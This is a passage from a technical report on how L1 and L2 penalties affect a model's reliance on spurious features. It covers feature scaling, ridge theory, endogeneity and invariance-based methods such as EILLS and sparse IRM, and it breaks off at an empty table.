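Duplicating a feature reduces the L2 penalty for using its signal, but not the L1 penalty. Splitting the signal into independent parts leaves the L2 penalty unchanged but multiplies the L1 penalty by five. A summary feature can therefore have a lower L1 penalty than several separate causes.

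The next table applies this to the one-cause example at λ = 0.25. It gives the weight on S in standardised units, summed over any copies, and the accuracy after a shift that makes S independent of U.

| Form of S | L1 weights | L1 accuracy after the shift | L2 weights | L2 accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, standard deviation 1 | U 0.75, S 0 | 100% | U 0.48, S 0.31 | 82% |
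| One input, standard deviation 5 | U 0, S 0.85 | 50% | U 0.29, S 0.63 | 64% |
| 25 copies, standard deviation 1 | U 0.75, S 0 | 100% | U 0.29, S 0.63 | 64% |

An image background resembles the third case because it covers many pixels that carry much the same information. A linear classifier on standardised pixels can therefore use the background with only a small L2 penalty by spreading weight across those pixels, but spreading the weight does not reduce the L1 penalty. Real pixels are noisy copies, so the classifier needs extra weight to make up for the noise, which raises the L1 penalty slightly.

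### What standardising repairs

Standardising gives S a standard deviation of 1 and so removes the advantage of scale. It doesn't remove copies, make a nonlinear link linear, or change the correlations that allow a model to use a summary feature with a small L1 penalty.

Different ways of putting features on a common scale can also lead to different selected sets. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, compared standardising with dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. They fitted the lasso to four real data sets and chose λ by cross-validation. On one of them, triazines, the five features with the largest weights after standardising all had a weight of zero under the other method. On another, w1a, two of the top five disappeared.

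Their main concern is binary features, which are 1 for a proportion q of the examples and 0 for the rest. Such a feature has a variance of q(1 − q), so it varies very little if almost every example has the same value. Suppose that switching the feature from 0 to 1 raises the outcome by β, and that the features are uncorrelated and there is no noise. The lasso then estimates the effect as β minus an amount that depends on the scaling. With λ measured per example, their formula gives:

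| What the analyst divides the feature by | Amount subtracted when q = 0.5 | Amount subtracted when q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4λ | 101λ |
| Standard deviation | 2λ | 10λ |
| Variance | λ | λ |

Standardising thus reduces the penalty's bias against rare features without removing it. In a hypothetical hospital, a ward code applies to half the patients and a symptom to one in a hundred, and each raises a risk score by one point in the training data. At λ = 0.15, the standardised lasso estimates the ward code's effect as 0.7 and drops the symptom. If the ward code is spurious and the symptom is a cause, the lasso has kept the wrong feature. The bias can also help, for example by removing a spurious watermark that appears on only a few scans. Larsson and Wallin did not study distribution shift, so how often each case arises is an open question.

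Dividing each feature by its variance treats common and rare features alike, but it makes the estimates noisier. Larsson and Wallin prove that, with this scaling, the probability that the lasso selects a binary feature approaches 1 as the feature approaches having the same value in every example, whether or not it has any effect. Variance scaling could therefore cause the lasso to select rare features that match the outcome by chance. They suggest choosing the scaling by its predictive accuracy, but this fails to detect spurious features, as does choosing λ by cross-validation.

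### The ridge result

Bombari and Mondelli give the most detailed theory of how a penalty interacts with an easily learned spurious feature. Their theory covers ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty.

Their measure of reliance, C, is the covariance between the original labels and the model's output on altered pictures, such as one where a truck replaces a boat but the water behind it stays. A high C implies that the model will make errors when the background no longer predicts the object. If outputs and labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error on the altered pictures is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), which is 0.4 when C is 0.6.

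For large data sets with many inputs, they prove that C is close to

θᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ

where θ holds the true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of all the inputs, and P keeps only the spurious inputs. The effective penalty τ is close to λ when examples far outnumber inputs and is larger otherwise. In words, the formula multiplies each spurious input's fitted weight by its covariance with the label and adds up the results.

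They then derive upper limits on C. One of them is proportional to

τ × (largest eigenvalue of the spurious covariance − smallest eigenvalue of the Schur complement) / (smallest eigenvalue of the Schur complement)

The largest eigenvalue is the variance of the spurious inputs along the direction in which they vary most. It is high when a few patterns dominate, as when whole backgrounds are blue or green, and Bombari and Mondelli use it to measure simplicity. The Schur complement is the covariance left in the spurious inputs once the core inputs are known. When it is small, the core inputs nearly determine the spurious ones, so the data contain little evidence for telling them apart.

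With one core input and one spurious input, both standardised, the Schur complement is 1 minus their squared correlation, which gives 0.75 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.19 for a correlation of 0.9. In the one-cause example, the L2 weight on S peaks at 0.13 when the correlation is 0.5 and at 0.31 when it is 0.9. The eigenvalue also affects the weight in this example. Replacing S with 25 near-copies raises the largest eigenvalue from 1 to about 25 and, at λ = 0.25, raises the total weight on S from 0.31 to 0.63.

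An upper limit can rise without the quantity rising, and these limits can be loose. In the one-cause example with a single S, C is 0.28 at λ = 0.25, while the tightest of their three limits is 0.9. Their experiments give more direct support. They took 10,000 pictures of boats and trucks and altered the backgrounds so that the variation spread more evenly over many directions. They divided the largest eigenvalue by the total variance to separate simplicity from the size of the background signal. The more the variation was concentrated in a few directions, the higher C was and the lower the error on ordinary test pictures.

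Their experiments also showed the conflict over λ that their theorem predicts. On both synthetic data and coloured digits, increasing the penalty over a range around λ = 0.1 reduced the test loss but increased C. The penalty lowers the test loss by reducing the effect of sampling noise on the weights. C kept rising until λ reached about 1 on the synthetic data and about 10 on the digits.

Only part of this ridge result applies to L1. A large eigenvalue can come from one input with a large scale, in which case both penalties are small, or from many similar inputs, in which case only the L2 penalty is small.

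### Availability and predictiveness

In an older experiment with neural networks, Murali, Puli and colleagues (*Beyond Distribution Shift*, 2023) separated how easy a feature is to learn from how well it predicts the label. They stacked two images, with the core image at the bottom and a spurious one on top, and both predicted the label perfectly in training. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on these stacked images and tested it with the top image blanked out.

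They measured difficulty by prediction depth, which is roughly the number of layers a network needs to reach its final prediction. The table gives the accuracy on the core image alone, with the average depth in brackets.

| Core image | Harder spurious image | Accuracy | Easier spurious image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Photographs (6.8) | 98.95% | Digits (2.2) | 50.75% |
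| Japanese characters (5.0) | Photographs (6.8) | 98.30% | Digits (2.2) | 50.48% |
| Digits (2.2) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.5% | Characters, one class marked with a white patch (1.1) | 68.78% |

Accuracy stayed above 98% when the spurious image was harder to learn. When the spurious image was easier, accuracy fell to about chance in two of the three pairs and varied widely between runs in the third, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Blanking out half the picture cannot explain these failures by itself, because it did not hurt accuracy in the other pairs. Every network scored at least 98.9% on ordinary validation data, so the two groups could not be distinguished by those scores.

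Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, went further by testing cases where the easier feature could be less predictive. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, meaning how well it agrees with the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a model can extract and use it. In their synthetic data, the core feature alone predicted 90% of labels correctly. They varied the accuracy of a second feature, the shortcut, up to the same level, and made it more available by increasing its scale. Because the two features were correlated, even the best possible classifier would sometimes use both, so they measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did.

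The networks relied more on the more available feature when both features were equally predictive. They relied more on this shortcut even when it was less predictive, provided the difference in scale was large enough. The bias was stronger in deeper networks. The same thing happened with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the larger circle was the more available feature.

In networks trained on the Waterbirds images, accuracy on pictures where the bird and background didn't match fell as the background became more predictive in training, and it fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or removing its colour improved this accuracy.

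In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) tried to measure availability in real images by calculating how closely a labelling of the images lined up with the directions in which a network learns fastest. On Waterbirds and on photographs of celebrities, shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels, although they were less predictive. On digits with a spurious patch in the corner, a larger patch had higher availability. Lim, Kim and Moon identified the shortcut labels from the trained network's predictions, so the network's agreement with those labels is not independent evidence. They also note that their measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

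### What the L1 penalty adds

The preference for available features appeared in these network experiments even though none of them tested an L1 penalty. Bombari and Mondelli also found substantial reliance on spurious features in a two-layer network with almost no penalty. An L1 penalty is therefore not needed to explain why networks learn shortcuts.

Hermann and colleagues found little bias towards the larger-scale feature in linear networks, but a clear bias once they added a nonlinear hidden layer. They also proved a version of this for very wide two-layer networks, assuming that the examples in each class lie close together. Lim and colleagues object that real classes are more spread out, and prove that a linear network then gives more weight to patterns shared by many training examples. This preference still reflects a form of predictiveness, because common patterns affect the average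 error more. Scale itself does not change the predictions of an unpenalised least-squares fit with a unique solution, because the weight on a larger input shrinks to match.

An L1 penalty makes the linear model depend on the scale of its inputs, and can drop the core feature altogether. A light penalty does less harm. In the one-cause example with S five times larger, λ = 0.05 gives weights of 0.78 on U and 0.18 on S, and 93% accuracy after the shift. Once λ passes 0.23, U drops out and that accuracy falls to 50%. Standardising the inputs removes this effect. When the causes are also well measured and data are plentiful, an L1 penalty can create reliance mainly through features that summarise several causes.

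A penalty on complexity can also keep spurious features out. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares learning to compressing the labels into as few bits as possible. Describing the model takes a fixed number of bits, while describing its errors takes more bits as the data grow. If a core feature needs 1,000 more bits than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example, it becomes the better choice after 10,000 examples. But if a spurious feature is more complicated than the core one and also predicts better, the penalty keeps it out only until there is enough data.

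Experiments tested both cases with digits that had a simple spurious colour and a spurious watermark drawn from a bank of random patterns. The networks switched features in the order the theory predicted. A small data set kept them from relying on the watermark, because learning all its patterns was not yet worthwhile.

The L1 penalty works in a similar way, but it penalises total weight instead of bits. It can exclude a feature that needs weights on many inputs, whether that feature is spurious or core. A rule that takes few bits to describe can still need a large total weight. For example, "average these 25 independent measurements" needs five times the total weight of a single input carrying the same signal.

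## Theory: why selecting predictors is not selecting causes

In the four-cause example, the L1 penalty caused all of the reliance on the spurious feature. Other spurious features, such as those caused by the label, belong in the best available predictor with or without the penalty, and more data only makes the estimates of their weights more precise.

### An effect of the label

Suppose a hospital records each patient's past exposure to a pollutant, X, and a score for how many tests doctors ordered, S. Exposure increases the severity of the disease, Y, and doctors order more tests when they judge the disease to be more severe. Let Y = X + noise of variance 1 and S = Y + noise of variance 0.25, where X also has variance 1. X and the two noise terms are Gaussian and independent.

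As an estimate of Y, X has an error variance of 1 and S has one of 0.25. The best combination weights each estimate in proportion to the inverse of its error variance, giving 0.2X + 0.8S, and least squares converges to these weights as the data grow. This combination has an error variance of 0.2, compared with 1 for exposure alone, but its weights are far from the causal effects. One more unit of exposure raises severity by 1, not 0.2, and ordering more tests does not raise it.

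With all three variables standardised and half the mean squared error as the loss, the lasso selects S when λ falls to 0.94 and uses S alone until λ falls to 0.24, when it adds X. In the table, a patient counts as severe if Y is above zero, and the last column gives the accuracy at a hospital that orders tests regardless of severity.

| Training | Weight on X | Weight on S | Accuracy on training-like data | Accuracy after the shift |
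|---|---|---|---|---|
| X only, no penalty | 0.71 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| No penalty | 0.14 | 0.85 | 90% | 54% |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 90% | 52% |
| L1, λ from 0.24 to just under 0.94 | 0 | 0.71, falling to 0 | 89% | 50% |
| L2, λ = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 88% | 61% |
| L2, λ very large | near 0 | near 0 | 87% | 64% |

After the shift, the lasso classifier that uses only S is 25 points less accurate than the one that uses only exposure. The unpenalised classifier is 21 points less accurate, so 21 of those points come from the data and the other four from the penalty. As the L1 penalty grows, reliance on S measured by its weight falls, as it must with two inputs, but the penalty lowers accuracy after the shift by dropping X. The L2 penalty helps here because it moves the ratio of the two weights from 6 towards 1.33, the ratio of the two inputs' correlations with Y.

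Lowering λ does not recover the causal weights here, however much data there is. It leads back to 0.2X + 0.8S.

A feature can be an effect and still be reliable, like the cow's shape. If doctors everywhere ordered tests in the same way, S would be a core feature too, and dropping it would multiply the error variance by five with no benefit. We can't tell from one hospital's records whether they do.

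### Endogeneity

The causal equation is Y = X + ε, where ε is the part of severity that exposure doesn't explain. S is Y plus noise, so it contains ε and has a covariance of 1 with it, which makes S endogenous. Least squares gives S a large weight because S helps to predict ε.

*Endogeneity in High Dimensions* (Fan and Liao, 2014) lists other sources of endogeneity, including omitted variables, measurement errors and biased selection of cases. Endogeneity also becomes more likely as the number of inputs grows. A genomics study may measure tens of thousands of genes, and the usual theory of variable selection requires every one to be uncorrelated with ε, an assumption researchers rarely check.

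Fan and Liao proved that penalised least squares fails when the requirement does not hold. Suppose the weights start at their correct values, 1 on X and 0 on S, so that the remaining error is ε. Giving S a small positive weight s lowers half the mean squared error by about s, because the covariance of S with ε is 1, and raises the L1 penalty by λs. A large enough λ could cancel the gain, but λ has to shrink towards zero as the data grow, or the weights on the relevant features stay biased. Once λ is below 1, moving a small amount of weight onto S lowers the objective.

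Their theorem covers the lasso and a broad class of other penalties whose strength shrinks in this way, and it assumes a bounded number of relevant features. If even one input is endogenous, whether or not it is relevant, no such method can both estimate the relevant weights accurately and exclude every irrelevant feature with a probability approaching 1. This failure is different from a violation of the irrepresentable condition, which concerns correlations among the inputs and assumes that none of them correlates with ε. Changing the penalty, as in the adaptive lasso, does not help with endogeneity because the problem comes from the squared-error loss.

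Fan and Liao's simulation used 200 examples and 50 inputs, of which five were relevant and the other 45 were irrelevant but endogenous. They used the SCAD penalty, which resembles the lasso's for small weights but stops growing for large ones. At a light penalty (λ = 0.1), the method selected all five relevant inputs and about 35 of the 45 irrelevant ones. At a heavy penalty (λ = 1), it still selected between two and three irrelevant inputs on average and missed more than one of the five relevant ones.

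Their own method selected exactly the five relevant inputs at λ = 0.1. It requires the residuals to be uncorrelated with the selected inputs and also with transformations of them, such as their squares. This gives twice as many equations as weights, so a wrong set of inputs usually cannot satisfy them all. In the hospital example, S alone can satisfy them because the data are Gaussian. The residual from predicting Y with S alone is therefore independent of S, and so uncorrelated with every transformation of S.

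Fan, Han and Liu (2014), in *Challenges of Big Data analysis*, looked for endogeneity in real data. They used the lasso to predict the activity of one gene, DDR1, from 12,718 others in 148 samples from prostate-cancer patients. With cross-validation, the lasso selected 37 genes. After a least-squares refit on those 37, the residuals were correlated with many of the other genes, more strongly than when the authors shuffled the samples to leave only chance correlations. They take this as stark evidence of endogeneity, but it is weaker evidence than that, because the residuals would look much the same if the lasso had missed some relevant genes.

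The same paper distinguishes endogeneity from chance correlation. It calls the latter "spurious correlation", using the term more narrowly than this report does. With 60 samples and 6,400 independent variables, some set of four variables will closely track almost any other variable by chance. A larger sample removes this problem but not endogeneity.

Irrelevant features therefore come in two kinds, which *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with photographs of cows and camels. The background colour is endogenously spurious because it helps to predict what the animal's shape leaves unexplained, and wrongly including it adds a bias that remains even as the data grow. The time of day of the photograph is exogenously spurious because it doesn't help with that prediction, and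 wrongly including it adds a little random error that fades with more data.

That contrast holds for ordinary least squares, but an L1 penalty can also make a model rely on exogenous features. This happened in the four-cause example, even though the spurious feature added no predictive information beyond the causes.

### What a second hospital adds

Suppose a second hospital's doctors are less consistent, so the noise in S has variance 1 instead of 0.25. The link between exposure and severity is the same at both hospitals, so the best weight on X alone is 1 at both. But the best weight on S alone falls from 0.89 at the first hospital to 0.67 at the second, and the best weights on X and S together change from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.5.

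Merging the two sets of records would lose this information. Least squares on the merged data gives 0.38X + 0.62S, which is also biased. Fan and colleagues show that pooling removes the bias only if the biases of the environments cancel, and that adding a penalty does not change this.

Their method, Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares (EILLS), keeps the environments apart. It chooses the weights that minimise

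average over environments of [ mean squared error + γ × Σⱼ (covariance of feature j with the residual)² ]

where the sum runs only over features with nonzero weights. If a set of features has the same best weights everywhere, those weights leave residuals uncorrelated with each selected feature in every environment, and the second term is zero. If the best weights differ, no single choice of weights can make it zero. The error term is needed as well, because a model with no features also has a second term of zero.

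| Features used | Best weights, hospital 1 | Best weights, hospital 2 | Objective at γ = 0 | Objective at γ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| S | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 2.08 |
| X and S | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.35 |

At γ = 0, the method is ordinary least squares on the merged records, and it uses both features. Once γ passes about 13, the objective is lowest when the model uses X alone, with its correct weight of 1.

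Fan and colleagues prove that this works under one main condition: for any set of features that includes one correlated with ε in the merged data, the best linear weights on that set must differ between at least two environments. If the weights are the same in every environment and the data are Gaussian, no method could distinguish that set from the right one. When the condition holds and γ is above a threshold, the correct weights are the unique minimum. With enough examples, which can come from as few as two environments, the method keeps every relevant feature and drops every endogenous one with high probability, and its error shrinks at the usual least-squares rate.

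The threshold for γ depends on how large the average bias is compared with how much the bias varies between environments. If 90% of the animals stand on their usual background in one data set and 60% in the other, a moderate γ is enough. A moderate γ is also enough at 51% and 53%, where the background is barely informative. At 90% and 89%, the background is a strong predictor whose strength hardly varies, so γ has to be much larger and the method needs more data.

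The condition can also fail by coincidence. In one of their examples, X and ε each have variance 0.5, and S is s times Y plus noise of variance 1. With s = 0.5 in one environment and s = 2 in the other, the best weight on S alone is 0.4 in both. S then looks as invariant as X and has the same average error, 0.5.

EILLS finds features whose relation to the outcome is stable across the environments it was given. These features are the direct causes if there are no hidden common causes and the environments differ through enough interventions on the other variables. If both hospitals ordered tests in the same way, EILLS would keep S, and the model would still be unreliable at a third hospital with a different policy.

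EILLS does little to remove exogenous features, because they do not bias the weights and so barely affect the second term, the invariance penalty. For data with more features than examples, Fan and colleagues add a penalty on the number of features used. This removes exogenous features, while the invariance penalty removes endogenous ones.

*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to nonlinear models with a method called FAIR. One neural network predicts the outcome. For each environment, a second network is trained to predict the first network's residuals from the same features. If it succeeds at all, the best prediction from those features in that environment differs from the shared prediction, and the training objective penalises the difference. The penalty detects features whose linear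 relation to the outcome is stable across environments but whose nonlinear relation is not.

FAIR has a guarantee like the one for EILLS. With enough data and a large enough γ, it estimates the outcome about as accurately as it would if the right features were known in advance. The paper calls the features FAIR finds "pragmatic direct causes". They are the true direct causes when the interventions vary enough, and otherwise the best substitute that can be identified from the available environments.

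### The cost of searching

These guarantees apply to the true minimum of the objective, and finding it can require checking every subset of features. With 50 features there are about 10¹⁵ subsets. FAIR replaces the yes-or-no choice for each feature with a smooth approximation that gradient methods can optimise. This works well in the paper's experiments but is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

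Gu and colleagues proved in a 2025 paper that it is NP-hard even to decide whether any non-empty set of features has the same nonzero best weights in two environments. They proved this for the simplest version of the problem, where the model is linear and all the covariances are known exactly. No fast method therefore works in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof converts a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a regression problem. Each clause in the puzzle lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold, and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. A clause can be satisfied in seven ways, and each way becomes one feature. In the first environment, the features are uncorrelated and every best weight is 1. In the second, features that stand for contradictory choices are correlated, which pushes their weights away from 1. One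 extra feature ensures that an invariant set must include exactly one choice per clause. An invariant set therefore exists only if the puzzle has a solution, and a fast method for finding an invariant set would also solve the puzzle quickly.

The problem stays hard even when there is only one invariant set, and even when an approximate answer would be enough. Finding a small set of good predictors is easier because the lasso, which replaces the count of features with the sum of absolute weights, usually predicts reasonably well even when it selects the wrong features. Finding an invariant set has no such fallback in the worst case, and Gu and colleagues warn that relaxations like the L1 penalty may not suit the problem.

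The method still uses an L1 penalty, but with a different penalty weight for each feature. This weight measures how much the best prediction from that feature alone varies between environments. In the hospital example, exposure has the same best coefficient at both hospitals, so its penalty is zero, while the test score's penalty is positive. With standardised inputs, the method drops the test score once γ passes about 3.5 and gives exposure its correct causal coefficient, without shrinking it.

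This simple form of the method requires the core features to be uncorrelated with one another in every environment. Otherwise, the weight of a core feature used on its own can change between environments just because its correlation with another core feature changes, and the method would then penalise that feature. A fuller version compares combinations of up to k features, and takes longer to run as k grows.

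Gu and colleagues also point out that strict invariance discards features that could help prediction. Suppose 95% of cows stand on grass in one data set and 70% in another. An invariant classifier does not use the grass, although it would help in any new place where more than half of the cows stand on grass. With an intermediate γ, the classifier keeps some weight on the grass, at the risk of more errors in places where most cows do not stand on grass.

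### Sparsity together with invariance

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises a model that is not optimal in every training environment. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) showed that IRM fails in large models. A linear model with more features than total training examples can fit every example exactly, which makes both its error and the invariance penalty zero in every environment. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples, a model that uses none of the core features can also reach zero error and zero penalty.

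Their remedy is to limit how much of the model can be active during training. A model restricted to a few features can no longer fit everything, so it again incurs a penalty for using a spurious feature. In their linear setting, where the outcome produces the spurious features and environments differ in how noisy those features are, they argue that a limit equal to the number of core features is enough to recover exactly those features. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

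Du and Banerjee showed in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* that the proof used an equality that does not hold for finite samples. Their corrected version keeps the logarithmic dependence on the total number of features and adds a polynomial dependence on the number of core features. They also prove that a sparsity limit without the invariance penalty does not recover the core features even with unlimited data. The same failure occurs in the hospital example, where a model allowed one feature and judged on its error picks the test score, which explains 89% of the variance in severity, over exposure, which explains 50%.

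Both papers compared sparsity, invariance and the two combined on images where a colour, a background or an added digit predicts the label in training but misleads the model at test time. The last row gives the accuracy of a model trained on data without the spurious feature.

| Training | Coloured digits, Zhou and colleagues | Objects on coloured backgrounds, Zhou and colleagues | Photographs joined to digits, Zhou and colleagues | Photographs joined to digits, Du and Banerjee |
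|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.6% | 51.6% | 39.5% | 44.9% |
| Sparsity only | 23.5% | 54.4% | 40.1% | 44.8% |
| Invariance only | 60.2% | 72.5% | 51.3% | 52.9% |
| Both | 73.6% | 87.4% | 63.9% | 62.4% |
| No spurious feature in the data | 74.5% | 87.9% | 83.7% | 77.9% |

Sparsity alone made almost no difference. Adding it to the invariance penalty improved results by 9 to 15 points, and in two of the four columns the result nearly matched the last row. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a new network could recover a digit's colour from the trained model's internal features. The new network succeeded 89% of the time after invariance training alone and 50% of the time, which is chance, after the combined training.

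Zhou and colleagues switched off weights throughout the network, and Du and Banerjee kept only the largest weights in its last layer, repeating the cut after every training step. Neither method applies an L1 penalty to input features. The sparse models in the last column kept 88% of their weights, so they provide little evidence about what heavy selection would do without the invariance penalty.

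### Can a penalty reduce confounding?

Janzing (2019) argues in *Causal Regularization* that ridge and lasso can bring the weights closer to the true causal effects, even with infinite data. In the paper's main setting, several inputs affect the outcome linearly, and a hidden common cause affects both the inputs and the outcome. This confounding distorts the least-squares weights.

An invented example shows how shrinking can help. Of ten nearly uncorrelated inputs, the first has a causal weight of 3 and the rest have causal weights of 0. The hidden cause shifts each fitted weight up or down by 0.3 at random, so the squared errors sum to 0.9. An L1 penalty of λ = 0.3 returns the other nine weights to zero and leaves the first at 3 or 2.4, which reduces the sum to 0.18 on average. The confounding here behaves much like sampling noise, except that more data would not reduce it.

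The benefit depends on the distortion having no particular relation to the causal weights, which the example assumed by saying "at random". It also depends on choosing λ well. Janzing notes that cross-validation does not help with this, because the hidden cause affects the held-out data in the same way as the training data. Janzing instead first estimates the strength of the confounding using a method from earlier work, and reports reasonable results on simulated data and some real data.

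*Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* (2022) derives the best penalty strength for learning a causal model with ridge regression. The analysis lets the numbers of examples and inputs grow together, and it emphasises the case where the causal mechanisms are independent, a standard assumption in causal learning. The best causal penalty rises steadily with a measure of confounding strength. This measure can be negative, when the causal signal dominates the statistical one. The best causal penalty is then lighter than the best penalty for prediction, and it can be zero or even negative, which enlarges the weights. For example, if a single input has a causal weight of 1 and confounding has already reduced the estimate to 0.5, any shrinkage moves the estimate further from the truth.

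The hospital example falls outside Janzing's setting, because S is an effect of the outcome and there is no hidden cause, but its weights can still be compared with the causal ones. In standardised units, the true causal weights are 0.71 on exposure and 0 on the test score. The unpenalised weights have a total squared error of 1.04. An L2 penalty of λ = 0.5 reduces this to 0.39, partly by raising the weight on exposure. The L1 penalty also reduces the error at every step, but never below 0.50, the error of a model with no features, because it shrinks the weight on exposure to zero before it removes the test score.

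## Experiments with spurious features planted in the data

An experimenter who adds a spurious feature to the data knows which feature it is, how it relates to the causes and when its link to the label breaks. The experimenter can therefore measure directly how much a penalty increases a model's reliance on the feature. Hong and colleagues tested L1 this way, first in simulations and then on digits, sentence pairs and hospital records.

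### One feature in place of two causes

The simulations use four independent causes, each with variance 1, and the outcome

Y = 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂

C₁ and C₂ are causes the analyst already knows. U₁ and U₂ are causes the analyst has not identified and cannot tell apart from the spurious feature S. The L1 and L2 penalties therefore apply only to the weights on U₁, U₂ and S, with λ = 0.001. In the test data, S is random and unrelated to everything else. Hong and colleagues made S in three ways.

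| Training version of S | Reported result |
|---|---|
| 1.5C₁ − 0.5C₂ | L1 and L2 both removed the reliance on S |
| −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂ | L1 put all the weight on S, and L2 split it between S and the causes |
| Y plus noise of variance 1 | Neither L1 nor L2 reduced the reliance on S |

The result for S = 1.5C₁ − 0.5C₂ occurs because S carries only information that the model can get from C₁ and C₂ without a penalty. Any weight on S therefore increases the penalty without improving the fit.

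When S = −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, a model can predict Y perfectly either from the four causes or as 4C₁ + S. The penalised weights sum to 3 in the causal formula and to 1 in the formula with S. Standardising S raises its weight to 2.29, its standard deviation, which is still less than 3. The L1 penalty is therefore lowest when the model drops U₁ and U₂, while the L2 penalty is lowest for a mixture of the two formulas. The table gives the weights that this set-up implies when S is standardised and λ is very small, and the mean squared error once S has become unrelated to the causes.

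| Training | U₁ | U₂ | S | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal weights | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No penalty, starting from zero | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 2.6 |
| L1 | 0 | 0 | 2.29 | 10.5 |
| L2 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 1.12 | 2.5 |

L1 doubles the weight on S and quadruples the error. After the shift, a model that used only C₁ would have an error of 5.25, which is lower than the L1 model's.

Hong and colleagues measured reliance on S by feeding the model 100 random values of S and taking the standard deviation of its outputs. They report that L2 also increased this reliance, but L2 makes almost no difference in the table. Any mixture of the two formulas fits the training data perfectly, so the unpenalised weights depend on where training starts. From a different start, the same L2 penalty could appear to reduce or increase reliance on S.

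The L1 result is this large because S is an exact combination of the other inputs. Moving weight to S therefore doesn't reduce accuracy on the training data, and even a tiny λ moves all of it. If S also contained noise of variance 1, the same λ of 0.001 would give it a weight of about 0.001 instead of 2.29. The experiment confirms the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its usual size.

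The failure with S = Y + noise is harder to explain as an effect of the penalties. The formula for Y has no noise term, so the four causes predict it perfectly and S can only add error. A fully trained model without a penalty would give S no weight. L1 would also give S no weight if S is standardised, because S would then need a weight of 4.7 to replace weights of 3 on the causes. L2 would give it a weight of about 0.02. Incomplete training may explain the failure. Gradient descent from zero quickly gives the standardised S a weight of about 2.3, then removes it about 87 times more slowly because S and Y are so similar.

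Hong and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the same data, penalising only the weights in its first layer of ten neurons. The penalties failed to remove even the S made from C₁ and C₂. The researchers suggest that depth weakens the penalty. This could happen, for example, if the later layers, which are not penalised, amplify the effect of small first-layer weights.

### Penalties that use outside knowledge

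The same experiments included two penalties that use information from outside the training data. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017) designed the first, the expert yielded estimates (EYE) penalty, in *Learning Credible Models* for cases where experts can list some features they know matter. They objected that, when features are correlated, the lasso may keep one that is merely associated with the outcome and drop one that is known to affect it.

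Let A be the sum of the absolute weights on unlisted features, and B² the sum of the squared weights on listed ones. The penalty is

A + √(A² + B²)

If a listed and an unlisted feature are exact copies, this penalty is lowest with all the weight on the listed one. If several listed features are copies of each other, they share the weight equally. A simpler combination, with L1 on unlisted features and L2 on listed ones, is unreliable. The L2 term grows with the square of the weight, so when the penalty is light and the weights are large, the model shifts towards the unlisted copy.

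Wang and colleagues tested EYE on 143,602 hospital stays, predicting which patients would catch a *Clostridium difficile* infection. Experts had marked 264 of the 4,739 inputs as known risk factors. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random infected patient above a random uninfected one, so 0.5 is chance. They also measured average precision, which is higher when the experts' risk factors are among the inputs with the largest weights.

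| Model | AUC | Average precision for experts' factors |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.760 | 0.032 |
| EYE | 0.753 | 0.204 |
| Experts' factors only | 0.598 | 1 |

A random ordering of the inputs would have an average precision of about 0.056, so the lasso ranked the experts' factors no higher than chance would. Yet the lasso predicted slightly better than EYE and far better than the experts' factors alone. Nobody planted a spurious feature here, and the test patients came from the same hospital a year later, so the comparison does not show which model would predict better elsewhere. EYE also depends on the experts' list. Wang and colleagues shuffled it in a second test, on deaths in intensive care, and the average precision fell only from 0.671 to 0.589. They suspect that the listed and unlisted inputs were so correlated that the data supported either set.

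In the simulation with S = −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, where C₁ and C₂ are the listed features, EYE makes the same mistake as L1. Putting all the weight on S lowers A, and also lowers B because S includes the contribution of C₂.

The second penalty comes from *Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023), which estimates how much changing each attribute would change the label. It then trains the classifier so that changing the attribute changes the classifier's output by the same amount. For a linear model, the paper uses a simpler version that divides each feature's penalty by the size of its estimated effect, so a feature with no effect gets a very large penalty.

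This penalty was the only one that removed the reliance on S in all three of Hong and colleagues' simulations, but they set it up knowing that S was spurious. They set the effect of S to 0.001 by hand and the effect of every other input to 1, which makes the penalty on S a thousand times heavier than on any other input. They did this to study the penalty separately from errors in estimating the effects.

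Those errors can be large. Kumar and colleagues made synthetic sentences containing a spurious attribute whose true effect was zero. When the attribute matched its confounder, a variable that also affected the label, in 99% of cases, their main estimator put the effect at 0.15 if the confounder was recorded and at 0.70 if it was not. Applying those two estimates to S = −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, with the squared weights that Hong and colleagues used, gives:

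| Estimated effect of S | Weight on S |
|---|---|
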